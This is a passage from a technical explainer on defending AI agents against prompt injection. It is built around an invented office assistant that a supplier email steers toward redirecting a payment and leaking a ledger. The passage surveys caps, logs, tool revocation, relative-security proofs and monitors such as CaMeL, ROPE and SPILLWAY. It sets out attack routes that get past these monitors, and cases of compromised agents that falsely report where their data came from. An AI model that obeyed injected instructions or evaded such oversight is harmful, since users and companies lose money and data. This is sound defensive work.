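This was a demonstration by a company that sells protection for agents, but Salesforce acknowledged the flaw and fixed it. Salesforce also regained the domain. *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025) reports that on 8 September it began restricting its agents to trusted web addresses. Somebody has to maintain an allowlist by checking who owns each domain and removing the ones the company no longer uses.

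### Keeping credentials out of the context

If an agent can read a password or access token, an attacker can make the agent send it out, then use it from another computer after the session ends. A company can prevent this by keeping its credentials in a separate program called a broker. The agent asks for an action, the broker adds the credential to the request, and only the service's answer enters the agent's context.

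With a broker, an attacker can't use the supplier's email to extract the token for the company's bank account. The company can also limit the token so that it expires after an hour and can pay invoices but not raise the payment limit. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly recommends going further and granting each dangerous permission only while a single approved action runs.

But the attacker doesn't need to see the token to benefit from it. If the agent asks the broker to pay £8,400 into the new account, the broker will make the payment unless another limit stops it. Red Hat describes a sandbox for Claude agents and claims that a compromised agent has "nothing to exfiltrate" because the sandbox contains no secrets. This is true of credentials, but the office assistant would still have the ledger to exfiltrate.

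A broker can leak the credential it protects. McKerchar points out that if the agent writes the web address of a request, an attacker can direct the request to their own server, and the broker may attach the credential to it. He recommends sealed tools, where the broker writes the whole request and the agent supplies only a few inputs. The agent can then use only the services that someone has written a tool for. A sealed payment tool still takes an account number from the agent, and the attacker may have chosen that number.

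### Capping amounts and frequency

A cap limits the damage an attacker can do with the permissions the agent has to keep. In O'Reilly's example, a procurement agent can approve invoices of up to $50,000, and those above $10,000 need a person's approval. When the agent tries to approve $1.2 million, ordinary software compares the amount with the cap, discards the request and alerts a person.

A $50,000 ceiling is too high to stop an £8,400 theft. If the company in the invented session required a person to review every payment above £500, the redirected payment would have to wait, but so would every genuine invoice above that amount. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved about 93 per cent of permission requests and paid less attention as the requests accumulated. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the approval rate doesn't measure how many attacks people miss. But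 the decline in attention suggests that a very low review threshold could make reviews less careful.

The company also has to limit the total, or the attacker can take £8,400 in sixteen payments of £500 and one of £400. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes a budget for each session that covers irreversible actions, computing costs and cumulative damage, among other things. Software outside the model deducts each action from the budget before it runs, and the agent can't raise the limit. An attacker might still take over several sessions in a day, so the company also needs a daily limit across all sessions.

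### What a cap is worth

The value of a cap is easiest to see with invented figures. A company runs 2,000 sessions a month, attackers take over 0.5 per cent of them, and each takeover costs £15,000. The company can reduce the expected loss with a £500 cap on the total of unreviewed payments in a session, or by preventing more takeovers:

| Situation | Calculation | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---|---|
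| No cap | 2,000 × 0.5% × £15,000 | £150,000 |
| £500 cap | 2,000 × 0.5% × £500 | £5,000 |
| No cap, thirty times fewer takeovers | 2,000 × (0.5% ÷ 30) × £15,000 | £5,000 |

To match the cap through prevention alone, the company would have to reduce takeovers from one in 200 sessions to one in 6,000. Newer models have achieved that on some tests, but Anthropic reports that the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 rose from about 0.1 per cent on a single attempt to between 5 and 6 per cent after 100 adaptive attempts. A company can also set a cap itself, without waiting for a laboratory to release a better model.

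The £5,000 figure depends on reviewers catching every fraudulent payment above £500. If they wrongly approve one in ten, an attacker who asks for £15,000 each time gets £1,500 on average, and the expected monthly loss is £15,000. The calculation also leaves out the staff time spent on reviews and the late payments they cause. Attacks can also cluster, which an average doesn't show. One successful email sent to many inboxes could produce a year's takeovers in a week.

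The largest omission is leaked data, which a payment cap doesn't limit and the company can't get back. McKerchar suggests alerts for unusually large uploads, but a small company's ledger may be no larger than an ordinary attachment.

### Delaying and reversing actions

Some actions can be delayed or made reversible. The company could hold each payment to a new account for 24 hours and keep earlier versions of the assistant's notes. *Parallax* (Fokou, 2026) describes a system that saves the existing state before a destructive action so that an operator can restore it. These measures help only if somebody notices the problem in time. If the agent tells the user that it paid the supplier's usual account, the 24 hours may pass without anyone checking.

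*Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of teaching slides from UT Austin, gives the example of a comment in submitted code that tells a coding agent to upload the user's private key. Restoring a saved copy of the files can't take back the key once it has been uploaded. A permission request helps if the user reads it carefully. A file sandbox prevents the agent from reading the key, and a network sandbox prevents the upload.

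### Logs the agent cannot alter

If an agent can edit its own log, an attacker who controls the agent can make it delete the evidence. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends append-only storage that the model can't reach, where software can add entries but can't change existing ones. The log should contain each proposed action, the decision to allow or refuse it, its destination and its result. In Muruaga's design, an action can't run unless the system can record it.

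Such a log adds little overhead. *ESAA* (2026), which applies the idea to software development, used about 15 kilobytes to log 86 events. It estimates that its required message format and checks add 200 to 500 tokens each time the system calls an agent.

The log doesn't stop the agent from following the supplier email's instructions, but it can show which account received the £8,400 and what the agent had read beforehand. An investigator still has to know what to look for. Anthropic warns that when an injection makes an agent leak data, the log may contain only a successful, authorised request. A company can also easily end up without a useful log. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, exports its activity records only if the user turns this on, and it leaves out the text of users' prompts by default. Claude Cowork's virtual machine hides the agent's activity from a company's usual security software,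 so administrators have to collect the records afterwards.

### What current products isolate

The main coding and office agents already use several of these limits, according to 2026 documentation from Anthropic and OpenAI. The OpenAI documents are *Agent approvals & security*, which covers Codex, and *Sandbox security*, which covers its Agents API, a service for developers who build their own agents.

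| Product | Where the agent's code runs | Network access | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with its sandbox on | On the user's computer; it can write only in the project folder | Off by default | The sandbox allows reading, so key files need a separate block |
| Claude Cowork | In a virtual machine with selected folders | Approved destinations only | They stay outside the machine, which gets a limited token for each session |
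| Codex on a user's computer | In a sandbox; it can write only in the project folder | Off by default | The user can make chosen files unreadable |
| Codex in the cloud | In a container on OpenAI's servers | Off by default once the agent starts | OpenAI removes configured secrets before the agent starts |
| OpenAI's Agents API | In the developer's environment, preferably a virtual machine | OpenAI advises approved destinations only | The main key stays outside; the agent's code can read a restricted key |

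The key that an agent can read in OpenAI's Agents API can only connect an environment to the service. Codex checks whether a permitted domain leads to a private address inside a company's network, but OpenAI says this check reduces the risk without eliminating it.

Most of these limits apply to code that the agent runs, but the office assistant does its damage through email and payment tools, which often operate outside the sandbox. Anthropic moved Cowork's local tool connections out of the virtual machine because they were hard to audit and maintain inside it. With the Agents API, some tools connect from OpenAI's servers, so a developer's network rules don't cover them. A company could therefore use a well-isolated product and still have no limit on who the agent can send its ledger to.

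### Testing the limits with a scripted takeover

A company can test the limits on its agent by assuming that the attack has already succeeded. Using a test bank account and made-up data, testers run a session normally up to some turn. A script then replaces the model and issues the most damaging calls that the tools accept. The testers record which calls take effect and add up the harm.

For the office assistant, suppose that the company has restricted the file tool and email recipients, capped unreviewed payments at £500 a day in total, and sent larger ones to a reviewer. A script that takes over in turn 3 might produce these invented results:

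| Scripted call | Result | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Open the staff records | Refused | None |
| Email the ledger to an unknown address | Refused | None |
| Email the ledger to the supplier | Sent | A leak, if the attacker can read the supplier's email |
| Pay £8,400 into the new account | Held for review | None, unless the reviewer approves it |
| Pay £500 into the new account | Paid | £500 |
| Pay another £500 the same day | Held for review | None, unless the reviewer approves it |
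| Save the new account to memory | Saved | Possible harm in later sessions |

The test measures the damage given a takeover, which is the L in the formula for expected loss. The attack success rate doesn't measure this damage, and *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) points out that it also can't show whether the model recognised an attack or other software blocked the action. Suppose two assistants both have an attack success rate of 1 per cent. The first has a model that resists 99 per cent of attacks and no limit on payments. The second has a model that obeys every attack, but its software blocks 99 per cent of the resulting actions. If both switch to a model that is easier to fool, only the first assistant's losses rise. The scripted test would reveal this difference.

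The turn k in which the script takes over matters less if the limits are fixed than if the company withdraws tools during the session. With fixed limits, a script that takes over in turn 1 can open the ledger itself, and one that takes over in turn 3 already has it in the context.

Fokou calls this method "Assume-Compromise Evaluation" and used it to send 280 harmful tool calls directly to Parallax. The system blocked 98.9 per cent of them, so about three got through, and it blocked no legitimate actions. With its strictest settings, it blocked all 280. Parallax can use classifiers and a language model for harder cases, so these rates don't measure fixed rules alone. A block rate also counts every call equally, although one large transfer can do more harm than a hundred deleted drafts.

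Muruaga's test is closer to a takeover in the middle of a session because the attacker's tool call came after the agent's first legitimate one. Without Muruaga's system, between 75 and 100 per cent of attempts to leak data succeeded in AgentDojo's four simulated settings. With it, none did, partly because it refuses dangerous combinations of actions. The success rate fell from 38.6 to 4.0 per cent for attempts to destroy data, and from 90.5 to 12.1 per cent for attempts to manipulate it. The system also reduced the share of tasks that agents completed, by 8.6 percentage points in one configuration and 13.9 in another. It doesn't check every value inside a permitted call, so a payment of the right size to the wrong account could still get through.

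Both tests used attacks that the testers chose in advance. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), which used a similar method, cautions that such results don't describe the worst case, because an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that none of them covers. Its own fixed rules missed 52.9 per cent of the harmful actions in an outside collection, though none were designed to evade them. Someone who knows the company's rules should therefore help to write the script. Testing this way is manageable for a payment tool with three inputs, but a terminal accepts any command, so the testers can never try them all.

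## Which tools should an agent lose once it has read untrusted content?

By the time an agent first reads untrusted content, it should have lost any tool that could do serious harm on an outsider's orders. In the invented session, a payment cap stays the same from turn 1 to turn 5, but revocation (withdrawing a tool during a session) lets the company give its assistant more freedom in turn 1 than in turn 4. A runtime monitor, an ordinary program outside the model that allows or refuses each tool call, withdraws the tools.

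Reading untrusted content triggers the revocation, whether or not anyone has detected an attack. No software can reliably predict whether the model will follow the hidden instructions in the supplier's email, but the monitor can easily detect that an outside email has entered the context. Assuming breach here means treating the session as compromised from that point on, even though nearly all suppliers' emails are harmless.

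### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Removing any one prevents the theft. When researchers reported such flaws in commercial products, the vendors usually blocked the route the data took out.

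The trifecta covers only stolen data, so it has nothing to offer against the instruction to pay a new account. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, covers both. Until somebody can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
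- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three for a task has to start a new session, or work under supervision such as a person's approval.

Read strictly, the rule forbids the office assistant from the start, because its tools give it all three properties in turn 1. Suppose the company tries to comply by keeping the email-reading tool off until the user needs it. In turns 1 and 2 the assistant has the ledger and the payment tool (B and C), which the rule permits. In turn 3 the user asks for a summary of the supplier's email, and the session gains A as well. The assistant can't give up B, because the ledger is already in its context. To stay within the rule, it has to lose the tools that give it C, so it can no longer send email, make payments or save notes.

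Meta allows an agent to change its pair of properties during a session. In its example, an agent browses the internet, then loses the ability to communicate before it accesses internal systems. Meta's only general advice on making this change safely is that developers should stop an attack from getting through A, B and C in turn.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule but objected to Meta's diagram, which marked every pair of properties as "safe". An agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do damage without seeing any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes every sensitive system, so an agent without it can only change things that don't matter. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk". On Ayzenberg's reading, the company's bank account is a sensitive system, so the rule applies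 to the redirected payment even if the assistant never opened the ledger.

### Labels for trust and confidentiality

A monitor can apply such a rule automatically if it labels the contents of the context. One label records whether an outsider could have written the text (trust), and another records who may see it (confidentiality). A value computed from several inputs gets the lowest trust and the highest confidentiality among them. Since a model computes each output from its whole context, one untrusted email lowers the trust label of everything the model produces afterwards.

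*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels messages and tool results and allows a tool call only if the decision to make it rests on trusted input. After turn 1 of the invented session, the context is trusted and confidential, so such a monitor would allow a payment. After turn 3, the context is untrusted and confidential, and the monitor would refuse any later payment because the decision to make it would rest partly on the supplier's email. Revoking tools at the first untrusted read is the same policy with one label for the entire context.

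The labels are only as accurate as the company's knowledge of who can write to each source. A calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders isn't a trusted source, as Dongol points out. The ledger may not be one either, if it includes the free-text references that customers type when they make a bank transfer. In that case, the agent first reads untrusted content in turn 1.

Labels on data can also miss information that leaks through the agent's choice of what to send. Suppose the agent sends the supplier "yes" or "no" depending on a model's answer to a question. Both words are public, so both pass a confidentiality check. But if the planted text makes the answer depend on whether the ledger shows a loss, the supplier learns whether there was one. Dongol proves that a small agent of this kind leaks and finds that it would still satisfy the confidentiality property FIDES enforces. CaMeL,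 another label-based design, has a strict mode intended to prevent this by also labelling each value with the conditions that led to it.

### What counts as a leak

The simplest security requirement, which computer scientists call noninterference, is that nothing an attacker receives may depend on the user's private data. This is too strict for a useful agent. For example, an assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's free times has to reveal private data to anyone who asks. The user could write a policy listing what the assistant may release, but would need a new one for each task.

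Dongol avoids both problems with relative security, which compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent. The two agents have the same plan, private data and monitor, but the reference agent's model reads untrusted content only as data and never follows instructions in it. Anything the reference agent reveals is treated as part of the task, so only what the real agent reveals beyond that counts as a leak.

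For a run r of an agent, let S(r) be the secrets (the private data it starts with or reads from trusted sources), A(r) the text the attacker supplies, and O(r) what the attacker observes. Two runs r₁ and r₂ form a leak if

A(r₁) = A(r₂) and O(r₁) ≠ O(r₂).

The attacker supplied the same text both times but saw different things, so the difference reveals something about the secrets. The real agent is relatively secure if, for each of its leaks (r₁, r₂), the reference agent has a leak (v₁, v₂) with the same secrets, meaning S(v₁) = S(r₁) and S(v₂) = S(r₂).

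Suppose a trusted planner fixed the office assistant's steps in advance: read the ledger, read the supplier's email and show the user a summary. The real agent and the reference agent each run twice with the same email, once with a ledger that shows a profit and once with one that shows a loss. If the real agent obeys the email, it sends the attacker a different ledger each time. The reference agent follows only the planned steps, so it sends nothing in either run. Because it can't reproduce the leak, the real agent isn't relatively secure.

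When the reference agent reproduces a leak, it may read a different attacker-written text from the one that caused the leak. So if planted text makes the meeting assistant send the user's free times, that is allowed under the definition, because the attacker could have got them with a genuine meeting request. Also sending a password reset code is not allowed, because no email would make the reference agent send the code.

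This allowance lets an agent count as relatively secure even if it gives away far more than the reference agent. Suppose the reference agent tells anyone whether their guess at a secret code is right, while an injection can make the real agent send the whole code. The real agent still counts as relatively secure, because an attacker could tell any two codes apart by guessing one of them to the reference agent. Dongol therefore also defines a stricter version, in which the reference agent's input can't depend on the secrets. Revocation at the first untrusted read meets the stricter version too.

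### The revocation theorem

The theorem is about a monitor that revokes a fixed set of tools when the agent first reads untrusted content. The agent is relatively secure if that set contains every tool an injection can call and no later trusted input restores any of them. This holds for every plan, no matter which texts the model obeys.

The proof compares the two agents step by step. Before the first untrusted read, the context contains no text from the attacker, so the agents behave identically. Afterwards, the real agent may attempt an injected call, but the monitor refuses it without the attacker noticing, and the reference agent waits. When the real agent returns to its plan, both agents make the same call and get the same answer from the monitor. Every run of the real agent therefore matches a run of the reference agent with the same secrets, attacker text and observations.

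Dongol used an AI coding tool to help generate the formal proofs. Isabelle, a program that verifies each logical step, checked them all, so any doubt about the theorem is mostly about how well its assumptions fit real agents.

### Why the revocation has to come first

The same work uses three small agents to show what happens when an agent loses the sending tool at different points. Each agent reads an untrusted email and a secret, and its plan revokes the tool with an explicit command.

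| Placement | Order of steps | When an injected message can go out | What it can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late | Email, secret, revocation | From the email until the revocation | The secret, and anything the agent already held |
| Middle | Email, revocation, secret | Between the email and the revocation | Anything the agent already held |
| Early | Revocation, email, secret | Never | Nothing |

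Under the middle placement, the agent loses its sending tool before it reads the secret, but it could still leak any private data it already holds, for example from an earlier session. The office assistant holds the ledger from turn 1, so the middle placement would expose the ledger just as the late one would.

A company could easily build the late or middle version by mistake. If the harness updates the assistant's permissions at the end of each turn, the assistant can read the supplier's email and send out the ledger within turn 3, before the update. The same can happen if the harness adds the email to the context before running the filter that decides whether to withdraw any tools. The monitor has to revoke the tools before the assistant reads the untrusted text, or in the same step that adds the text to the context.

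Relative security originally dealt with processors that run instructions ahead of time, a behavior the Spectre and Meltdown attacks exploited. The code that would leak already exists in those programs, so engineers can place a barrier just before it. In an agent, the injection adds a new leaking call, which the model may make at any point after it reads the untrusted content, so the barrier has to come before the read.

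### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires a trusted planner to fix the plan before the agent reads any untrusted content. It doesn't cover agents whose model chooses every call, because without a plan there is no reference agent to compare them with. The office assistant is one of these, and so are the ReAct agents that Rashidi tested. Revocation still limits what these agents can do. If the monitor refuses to send email after turn 3, the agent can't email the ledger, whatever its model chooses. But the company has no proof that it closed every other route for leaking the ledger.

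Another assumption is that each injection produces a single call. Dongol gives an example in which the plan is to send an email's text back to its author, but the planted text runs a small program. The program makes no call, but it replaces the stored text with a secret, which the plan's permitted call then sends. Revocation doesn't stop this unless the system also discards whatever the program wrote.

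The model also has to obey on a schedule that doesn't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's answers. But a real agent usually sees a refusal in its context and may try another route. Tools whose reply depends on the request are also excluded. For instance, an attacker who runs a search engine could read private data in a query and choose the results accordingly.

The final assumption is that the attacker sees only the content and order of the messages that reach them, and can't time the agent's steps or see which calls the monitor refused. In one of the examples, a user's private setting determines whether the agent may use an internal tool, so an attacker who sees the error message after an injected call learns the setting. Even showing the user a reply can break this assumption if displaying it loads an image from the attacker's server.

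The original theorem covers leaks but not other harmful actions, such as an unwanted payment. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) closes much of this gap with a second comparison, relative integrity. Roughly, it requires that an attacker could make the reference agent do anything they can make the real agent do, given the same trusted inputs. Revoking every injectable tool at the first untrusted read also ensures relative integrity, under similar assumptions about the plan and the injections.

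But a stolen payment can satisfy relative integrity. In one example, the user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. If the invoice contains an instruction to pay Mallory £1,000 as well, the extra payment violates relative integrity, because the reference agent pays only once. If the instruction is instead to change the payee to Mallory, the payment satisfies relative integrity, because the reference agent pays whomever the invoice names and the attacker could have got the money by naming Mallory in the payee field. The redirected £8,400 therefore counts as an attack if the plan takes the account number from the ledger, but not if the plan takes it from the supplier's correspondence.

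### What happens to the payment in turn 5

The office assistant has five abilities, and the company can decide on each of them separately once the supplier's email has entered the context.

| Tool | After the first untrusted read | What the attacker loses | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send email | Revoked | The ledger | Replies to suppliers and customers |
| Save notes | Revoked | A lasting record of the new account | Harmless reminders |
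| Make payments | Revoked | The £8,400 | The payment in turn 5 |
| Read company files | Kept | Nothing | Nothing |
| Read email | Kept | Nothing | Nothing |

Reading is acceptable here only because the assistant has no remaining way to send out what it reads. If it could open web pages, the monitor would have to revoke that ability too, since an attacker who runs two pages can learn a secret by seeing which one the assistant opens.

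All three of the email's instructions now fail. Turn 4 still works, because the assistant can write the notice about opening hours without a tool. But in turn 5 the monitor blocks the payment that the user wants.

Restoring the payment tool at that point is unsafe, even though the new request comes from the user. Dongol shows why with an agent that works in a loop. Each day the user gives it a confidential report, which restores the sending tool, and the agent then reads an email, which revokes it. On the second day, the new report restores the tool while the first day's email is still in the context, and the model obeys that email and sends out the new report. In the same way, the model could obey the supplier's email in turn 5.

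Relative security doesn't account for the missed payment, because the reference agent works under the same monitor and can't pay either. A monitor that refused every call would pass the test, so the company has to count completed tasks separately. In the invented session the assistant completes four of five requests, but an assistant that opened the inbox every morning would have no payment tool for the rest of the session. In Dongol's analysis of a banking task from AgentDojo, revocation likewise stops both the injected transfer and the legitimate bill payment.

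### Ways to make the payment anyway

The most direct remedy is to start a new session. The monitor can safely restore the tools when the context is empty, and both the Rule of Two and Dongol's version for loops rely on this. The new session has to start without anything the model retained from the email, including saved notes and any summary of the earlier conversation, because these may reintroduce the claim that the supplier has changed banks.

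Even in a clean session, the assistant loses the payment tool again if it opens the £8,400 invoice to find out what to pay, because the supplier wrote that too and it is therefore untrusted content. The user can avoid this by typing the amount and telling the assistant to take the account number from the ledger. That is little work for one payment, but it removes most of the benefit if the user wants the assistant to pay 40 invoices.

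Alternatively, the company can use the dual-LLM pattern, in which a quarantined model without tools reads untrusted content, such as the email, and answers questions about it. The planner that holds the tools never sees the content. An injection then can't add a tool call, but it can still corrupt an answer. In one of Dongol's examples, the quarantined model receives the user's private notes along with an email and quotes the notes in a reply, which the plan then sends to the attacker. Labels can prevent this by blocking any reply computed from the notes, but this also blocks legitimate replies.

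The office assistant's task in turn 3 is easier because summarising the supplier's email doesn't require the ledger. The quarantined model can read only the email and show its summary to the user without adding it to the planner's context. The assistant keeps its payment tool and can use the ledger to pay in turn 5. The summary may still contain the false claim about a new account, and the user may believe it. If the planner needs information from the email, the company can restrict the answer to fixed fields, such as an amount and a date. This keeps out instructions, but an attacker can still put a false amount in the field.

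The remaining option is to keep the payment tool and check each call. In the AgentDojo case, Dongol considers having the monitor consult a list of known billers before each payment. This lets the legitimate bill through and blocks payments to unlisted accounts, though an injection could still make the agent pay a listed biller twice. A more general method tracks provenance, the record of where each value came from. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) proposes PACT, a monitor that tracks provenance for each input of a tool call, so that an outsider's text can't determine a sensitive input such as the recipient. PACT doesn't cover a dangerous call made entirely with trusted values, or harmful text inside an input that is allowed to contain outside content.

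For the payment in turn 5, checking the call disrupts the user's work least. The monitor can compare the proposed account number with the one in the ledger, as long as the agent can't edit the ledger, and a person can approve the exact payment if the supplier really has changed banks. The check works even if the context contains an injection, so the invoice can stay there. Checking calls would protect outgoing email less well, because the agent could send the ledger to a familiar address. The company can leave the email and notes tools revoked until the next session, since the user needs neither in turns 4 and 5.

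## How can a later tool call be approved when the agent proposing it may be compromised?

A monitor can approve a call from a compromised agent if it checks the values in the call against sources the attacker couldn't have written. In turn 5, the office assistant proposes to pay £8,400 into an account whose number appears only in the supplier's email. A check on the tool's name passes this call, because the company lets the assistant make payments and the user has just asked for one. A check on where each value came from distinguishes this payment from a correct one, because the supplier's usual account number is in the ledger and the new one isn't.

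The monitor can't find out where a value came from by asking the agent. If the email told the agent to say the number came from the ledger, the agent may say so. CaMeL, ROPE, SPILLWAY and Agent-Sentry all check where values came from, but they accept different evidence.

### CaMeL: writing the plan before reading the email

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL in 2025. It extends the dual-LLM pattern with a record of where each value came from. For the payment in turn 5, it would work as follows:

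1. A planner model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: look up the supplier's account in the ledger, get the amount from the invoice, make the payment.
2. A quarantined model without tools reads the invoice and extracts the amount.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and tags each value with its source.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter tests the tags against the company's policy.

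The company has to trust the user's request, the planner, the interpreter and the policy. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, an injection that reaches the quarantined model can only change a variable's value.

The tags stop a harmful call only if the policy checks the right ones. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an example in which the quarantined model takes a recipient's address from an untrusted email, and the address keeps its untrusted tag. The policy checks only the tags on the subject and body, so the message is sent, which is the correct result in that example. But a company would lose the £8,400 in the same way if its payment policy checked the tag on the amount and not the one on the account number.

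CaMeL's main weakness is that the planner has to write the program before anything has read the material. In *ROPE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDyn, a benchmark of coding, shopping and everyday tasks in which the agent has to change its plan as it reads. CaMeL completed none of the tasks, even without an attack, so its resistance to attacks there means little.

Later work keeps the planner separate from the quarantined model. *CaMeLoT* also checks the whole plan before it runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies the separation to several agents, so that text one agent fetches from a database is still treated as untrusted when it reaches the next agent.

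### ROPE: a rule for the origin of each value

ROPE lets the agent choose its own steps and checks only the values in its calls. It accepts values from three places: the user's request and account identity, content from an authenticated source that the user named, and protected fields in the user's own records. The check has four stages:

1. Before the agent goes into use, engineers list every tool that changes something and every input through which an attacker could do harm. Each input gets a default rule.
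2. At the start of a task, a language model called the router reads the request, the user's account facts and this list, but no untrusted content. It can replace a default rule with one that suits the task, for example to allow a payee from the user's records.
3. As the agent works, a labeller records the origin of each tool result from the platform's own metadata, ignoring anything the content claims about itself.
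4. When the agent proposes a call, ordinary code compares each sensitive value with the texts its rule accepts.

Suppose the agent calls tool f at step t, with the value x for a sensitive input p. The call may run only if, for every such input,

x ∈ Admₜ(π(f, p)),

where π(f, p) is the rule for that input and Admₜ is the set of values the rule accepts, given what the agent has read so far. A value has to occur whole in an accepted text. If the ledger contains account 12345678, an attacker who owns account 5678 gains nothing from the match.

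In turn 5, the rule for the account number would accept a number from the request or the records, so the ledger's number passes and the email's fails. Ma and colleagues prove that rewording untrusted content can't change the decision on a given value, although it can still change which calls the agent attempts.

This works only if the company prepares its records. ROPE treats an ordinary file as one block that anyone may have written in, so a ledger kept as a spreadsheet wouldn't count as a trusted record. The account numbers need to be in protected fields in an accounting system. The agent must also be unable to create its own evidence. If the assistant's notes counted as records, it could save the new account in turn 3 and use that note to justify the payment in turn 5. ROPE therefore requires any value the agent writes into a trusted field to pass a rule at least as strict as the rules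 for the inputs that later use it.

An authenticated sender is weaker evidence than a record. If the user says "pay as the supplier's email tells you", the router may accept values from the supplier's address. This blocks an impostor but not someone who has broken into the supplier's mailbox.

With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn, ROPE reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 49.6 to 0.3 per cent. The agent using ROPE completed 29.4 per cent of tasks under attack and 36.7 per cent without an attack. With neither an attack nor a defence, it completed 46.7 per cent. These results depend on a capable router, in this case Claude Opus 4.8. With Gemini 3 Flash as the router, the ASR rose to 5.8 per cent. Forbidding routers to loosen the default rules brought the ASR to zero, but with the cheaper routers the agent then completed at most 18.3 per cent of tasks without an attack.

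Ma and colleagues also tested ROPE against AgentLAB's multi-step attacks.

| Model behind the agent | ASR, no defence | ASR with ROPE | Tasks completed under attack with ROPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.0% | 0.0% | 40.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.7% | 0.0% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.8% | 0.0% | 47.2% |

Spreading an attack over several steps changes when the agent reads the attacker's text, but the harmful value still comes from that text. MELON, which reruns the agent with the user's request hidden and flags tool calls that appear in both runs, also kept the attack success rate at or below 0.4 per cent. But agents using it completed only 13.9 to 26.8 per cent of tasks under attack.

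Across both main benchmarks and all models, 51 standard attacks got past ROPE. In 23, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, such as a recommendation for the attacker's hotel, so there was no tool call to check. In 21, the agent sent harmful content to a legitimate recipient, such as a phishing link to a colleague the user had named. In the other seven, the user had let untrusted content alone determine a sensitive value. An injection could also make the agent choose the wrong value from a trusted source, such as another supplier's account in the ledger.

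### SPILLWAY: checking targets without a router

*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) does not use the router. Many tools return structured results, in which an email's sender or a payment's account has its own field and the message body is free text. SPILLWAY indexes the identities that read-only tools return in these dedicated fields. It then tests the target of each call, meaning the person, account or file the call would affect.

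A target that the user named passes this test. A target from a tool result passes only if it is in the index and does not also appear in untrusted free text. A fixed rule may still admit a target that fails, for instance if it is a contact detail of someone the user named. A local language model can reconsider some of the remaining refusals. The company has to trust the user's request, the tools and their field definitions.

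SPILLWAY also removes suspected instructions before the agent reads them, and the local model can never approve a target that appears in the removed text. In a test without this step, the local model approved a transfer to the attacker's account because the user had asked the agent to "pay the bill". One removal rule covers claims that a payee's account has changed, so it would probably delete the new account from the supplier's email in turn 3. It could also delete a genuine notice, and the user would get a summary that doesn't mention the change.

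On AgentDojo, none of 2,847 standard attacks on three models sent anything to a target the user hadn't named. The agents completed 47.4 per cent of tasks under attack, compared with 41.7 per cent with no defence. The removal step helps to explain this improvement, because an agent that never reads the injection isn't distracted by it. But one of the removal rules matches the benchmark's own attack template, which a real attacker has no reason to use, so the completion rate is probably higher than it would be against real attacks. The security result is more reliable, because the target check alone also stopped every attack in tests on one model.

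Lim and colleagues compared SPILLWAY with ROPE on seven sets of tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent:

| Defence | ASR | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| SPILLWAY | 0.0% | 54.2% |
| ROPE, with Claude Opus 4.8 as router | 1.5% | 46.8% |
| ROPE, with GPT-4o-mini as router | 1.3% | 36.1% |

They were testing a competitor's system, and the attack success rate (ASR) they reported leaves out attacks that involve no target. Against a stronger attacker trained by reinforcement learning, SPILLWAY's ASR was 0.6 per cent and ROPE's was 0.7 per cent. That attacker's texts were written in advance and not adjusted to SPILLWAY.

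SPILLWAY's guarantee assumes that attackers write only free text. But anyone who sends an email also determines its sender field, which puts their address in the index. If the hidden text told the assistant to reply with the ledger and never repeated that address, the target check alone would allow the reply. When Lim and colleagues had attackers write from their own addresses, only one of 126 attacks worked on the undefended agent. The target check stopped that attack because its text repeated the attacker's address.

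### Agent-Sentry: limits learned from past runs

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) derives the limits from the agent's earlier behaviour. (Zhang and colleagues' AgentSentry is a different system.) A classifier first compares the sequence of calls and the origins of their values with recorded runs, some harmless and some attacked, then allows the call, blocks it or leaves it undecided. For undecided calls, ordinary code checks whether the sensitive values are on a list from earlier harmless runs and come from trusted sources. A language model decides the remaining cases after reading the request and short excerpts of the untrusted text.

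The supplier's usual account would be on the list. The new one would probably reach the language model, which checks for commands where a document should contain only information. The model might well block a payment based on "use this account instead". Sequeira and colleagues concede that it won't reliably catch a fake invoice that looks real but contains the attacker's account number.

Sequeira and colleagues tested Agent-Sentry by replaying recorded runs from AgentDojo and AgentDyn. It blocked 94.3 per cent of the injections that had succeeded in those runs and allowed 95.1 per cent of harmless runs. Because of this method, the figures aren't an attack success rate (ASR) or a utility under attack. If 40 per cent of attacks succeed against an undefended agent, blocking 94.3 per cent of those would leave an ASR of about 2.3 per cent. A replay also can't show whether the agent would have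 finished the user's task after a block.

Agent-Sentry relies partly on the agent, which must report the source of each value when it makes a call. A compromised agent can report a false source, so the system also searches earlier untrusted results for the same value. This search finds a number copied from the email but might miss one that the agent has reformatted.

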